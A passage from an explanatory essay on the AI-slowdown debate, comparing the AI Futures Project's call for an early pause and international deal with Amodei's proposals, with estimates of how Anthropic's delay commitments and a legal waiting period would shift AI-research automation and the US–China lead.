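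The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the group doesn't expect people to become confident within a year or two that they know how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI. It thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. It wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, the group would favour resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

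Amodei and Lifland both take seriously the danger that AI will speed up AI research, but they have different plans because they disagree about how long alignment needs. That disagreement matters because of the size of the American lead. In August the AI Futures Project estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. The United States could therefore slow down alone if a year is enough for alignment, but it would need an agreement with China if alignment takes five. A disagreement between six months and nine months would matter much less, because both are shorter than the estimated lead.

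The group's position is also firmer than it was in August, when its members were divided about whether to slow down aggressively and immediately. A change in timelines doesn't seem to be the main reason. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published later that month, shortened their timelines only slightly. In December, Lifland's argument was about how long alignment would take and how to persuade China.

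Lifland's estimates also show that a delay can be costly for one company but barely slow AI as a whole. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company can still make progress.

Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's commitments would delay takeoff more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help develop later ones. Using his takeoff model, he estimates that keeping this up throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half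 to five months. Even the legal requirement would add much less time than Amodei's extra year.

### Governments that rejected a slowdown

According to Alberto, Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook", and the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the United States dominant. These objections are about rivalry, and neither government is quoted as saying that AGI is far away or that alignment is easy.

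Trump's reason is compatible with expecting a fast takeoff, in which a lead of a few months could be decisive. But as Martin and his co-authors argued, winning the race is no use if alignment is so hard that nobody can control what the winner builds.

Supporters of a slowdown have tried to answer the objection about China without relying on China's goodwill. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. It estimates the American lead in capabilities at four to eight months, but thinks China would take longer than that to catch up if American progress stopped, because China depends partly on copying American models and methods. American companies also can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. If the United States went at full speed, China could therefore steal superhuman AI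 soon after it was built, while a slowdown that gave companies time to improve their security might leave the United States further ahead. That depends on how quickly companies can secure their models and how much China's progress relies on American progress. Governments can investigate both without forecasting when AGI will arrive.
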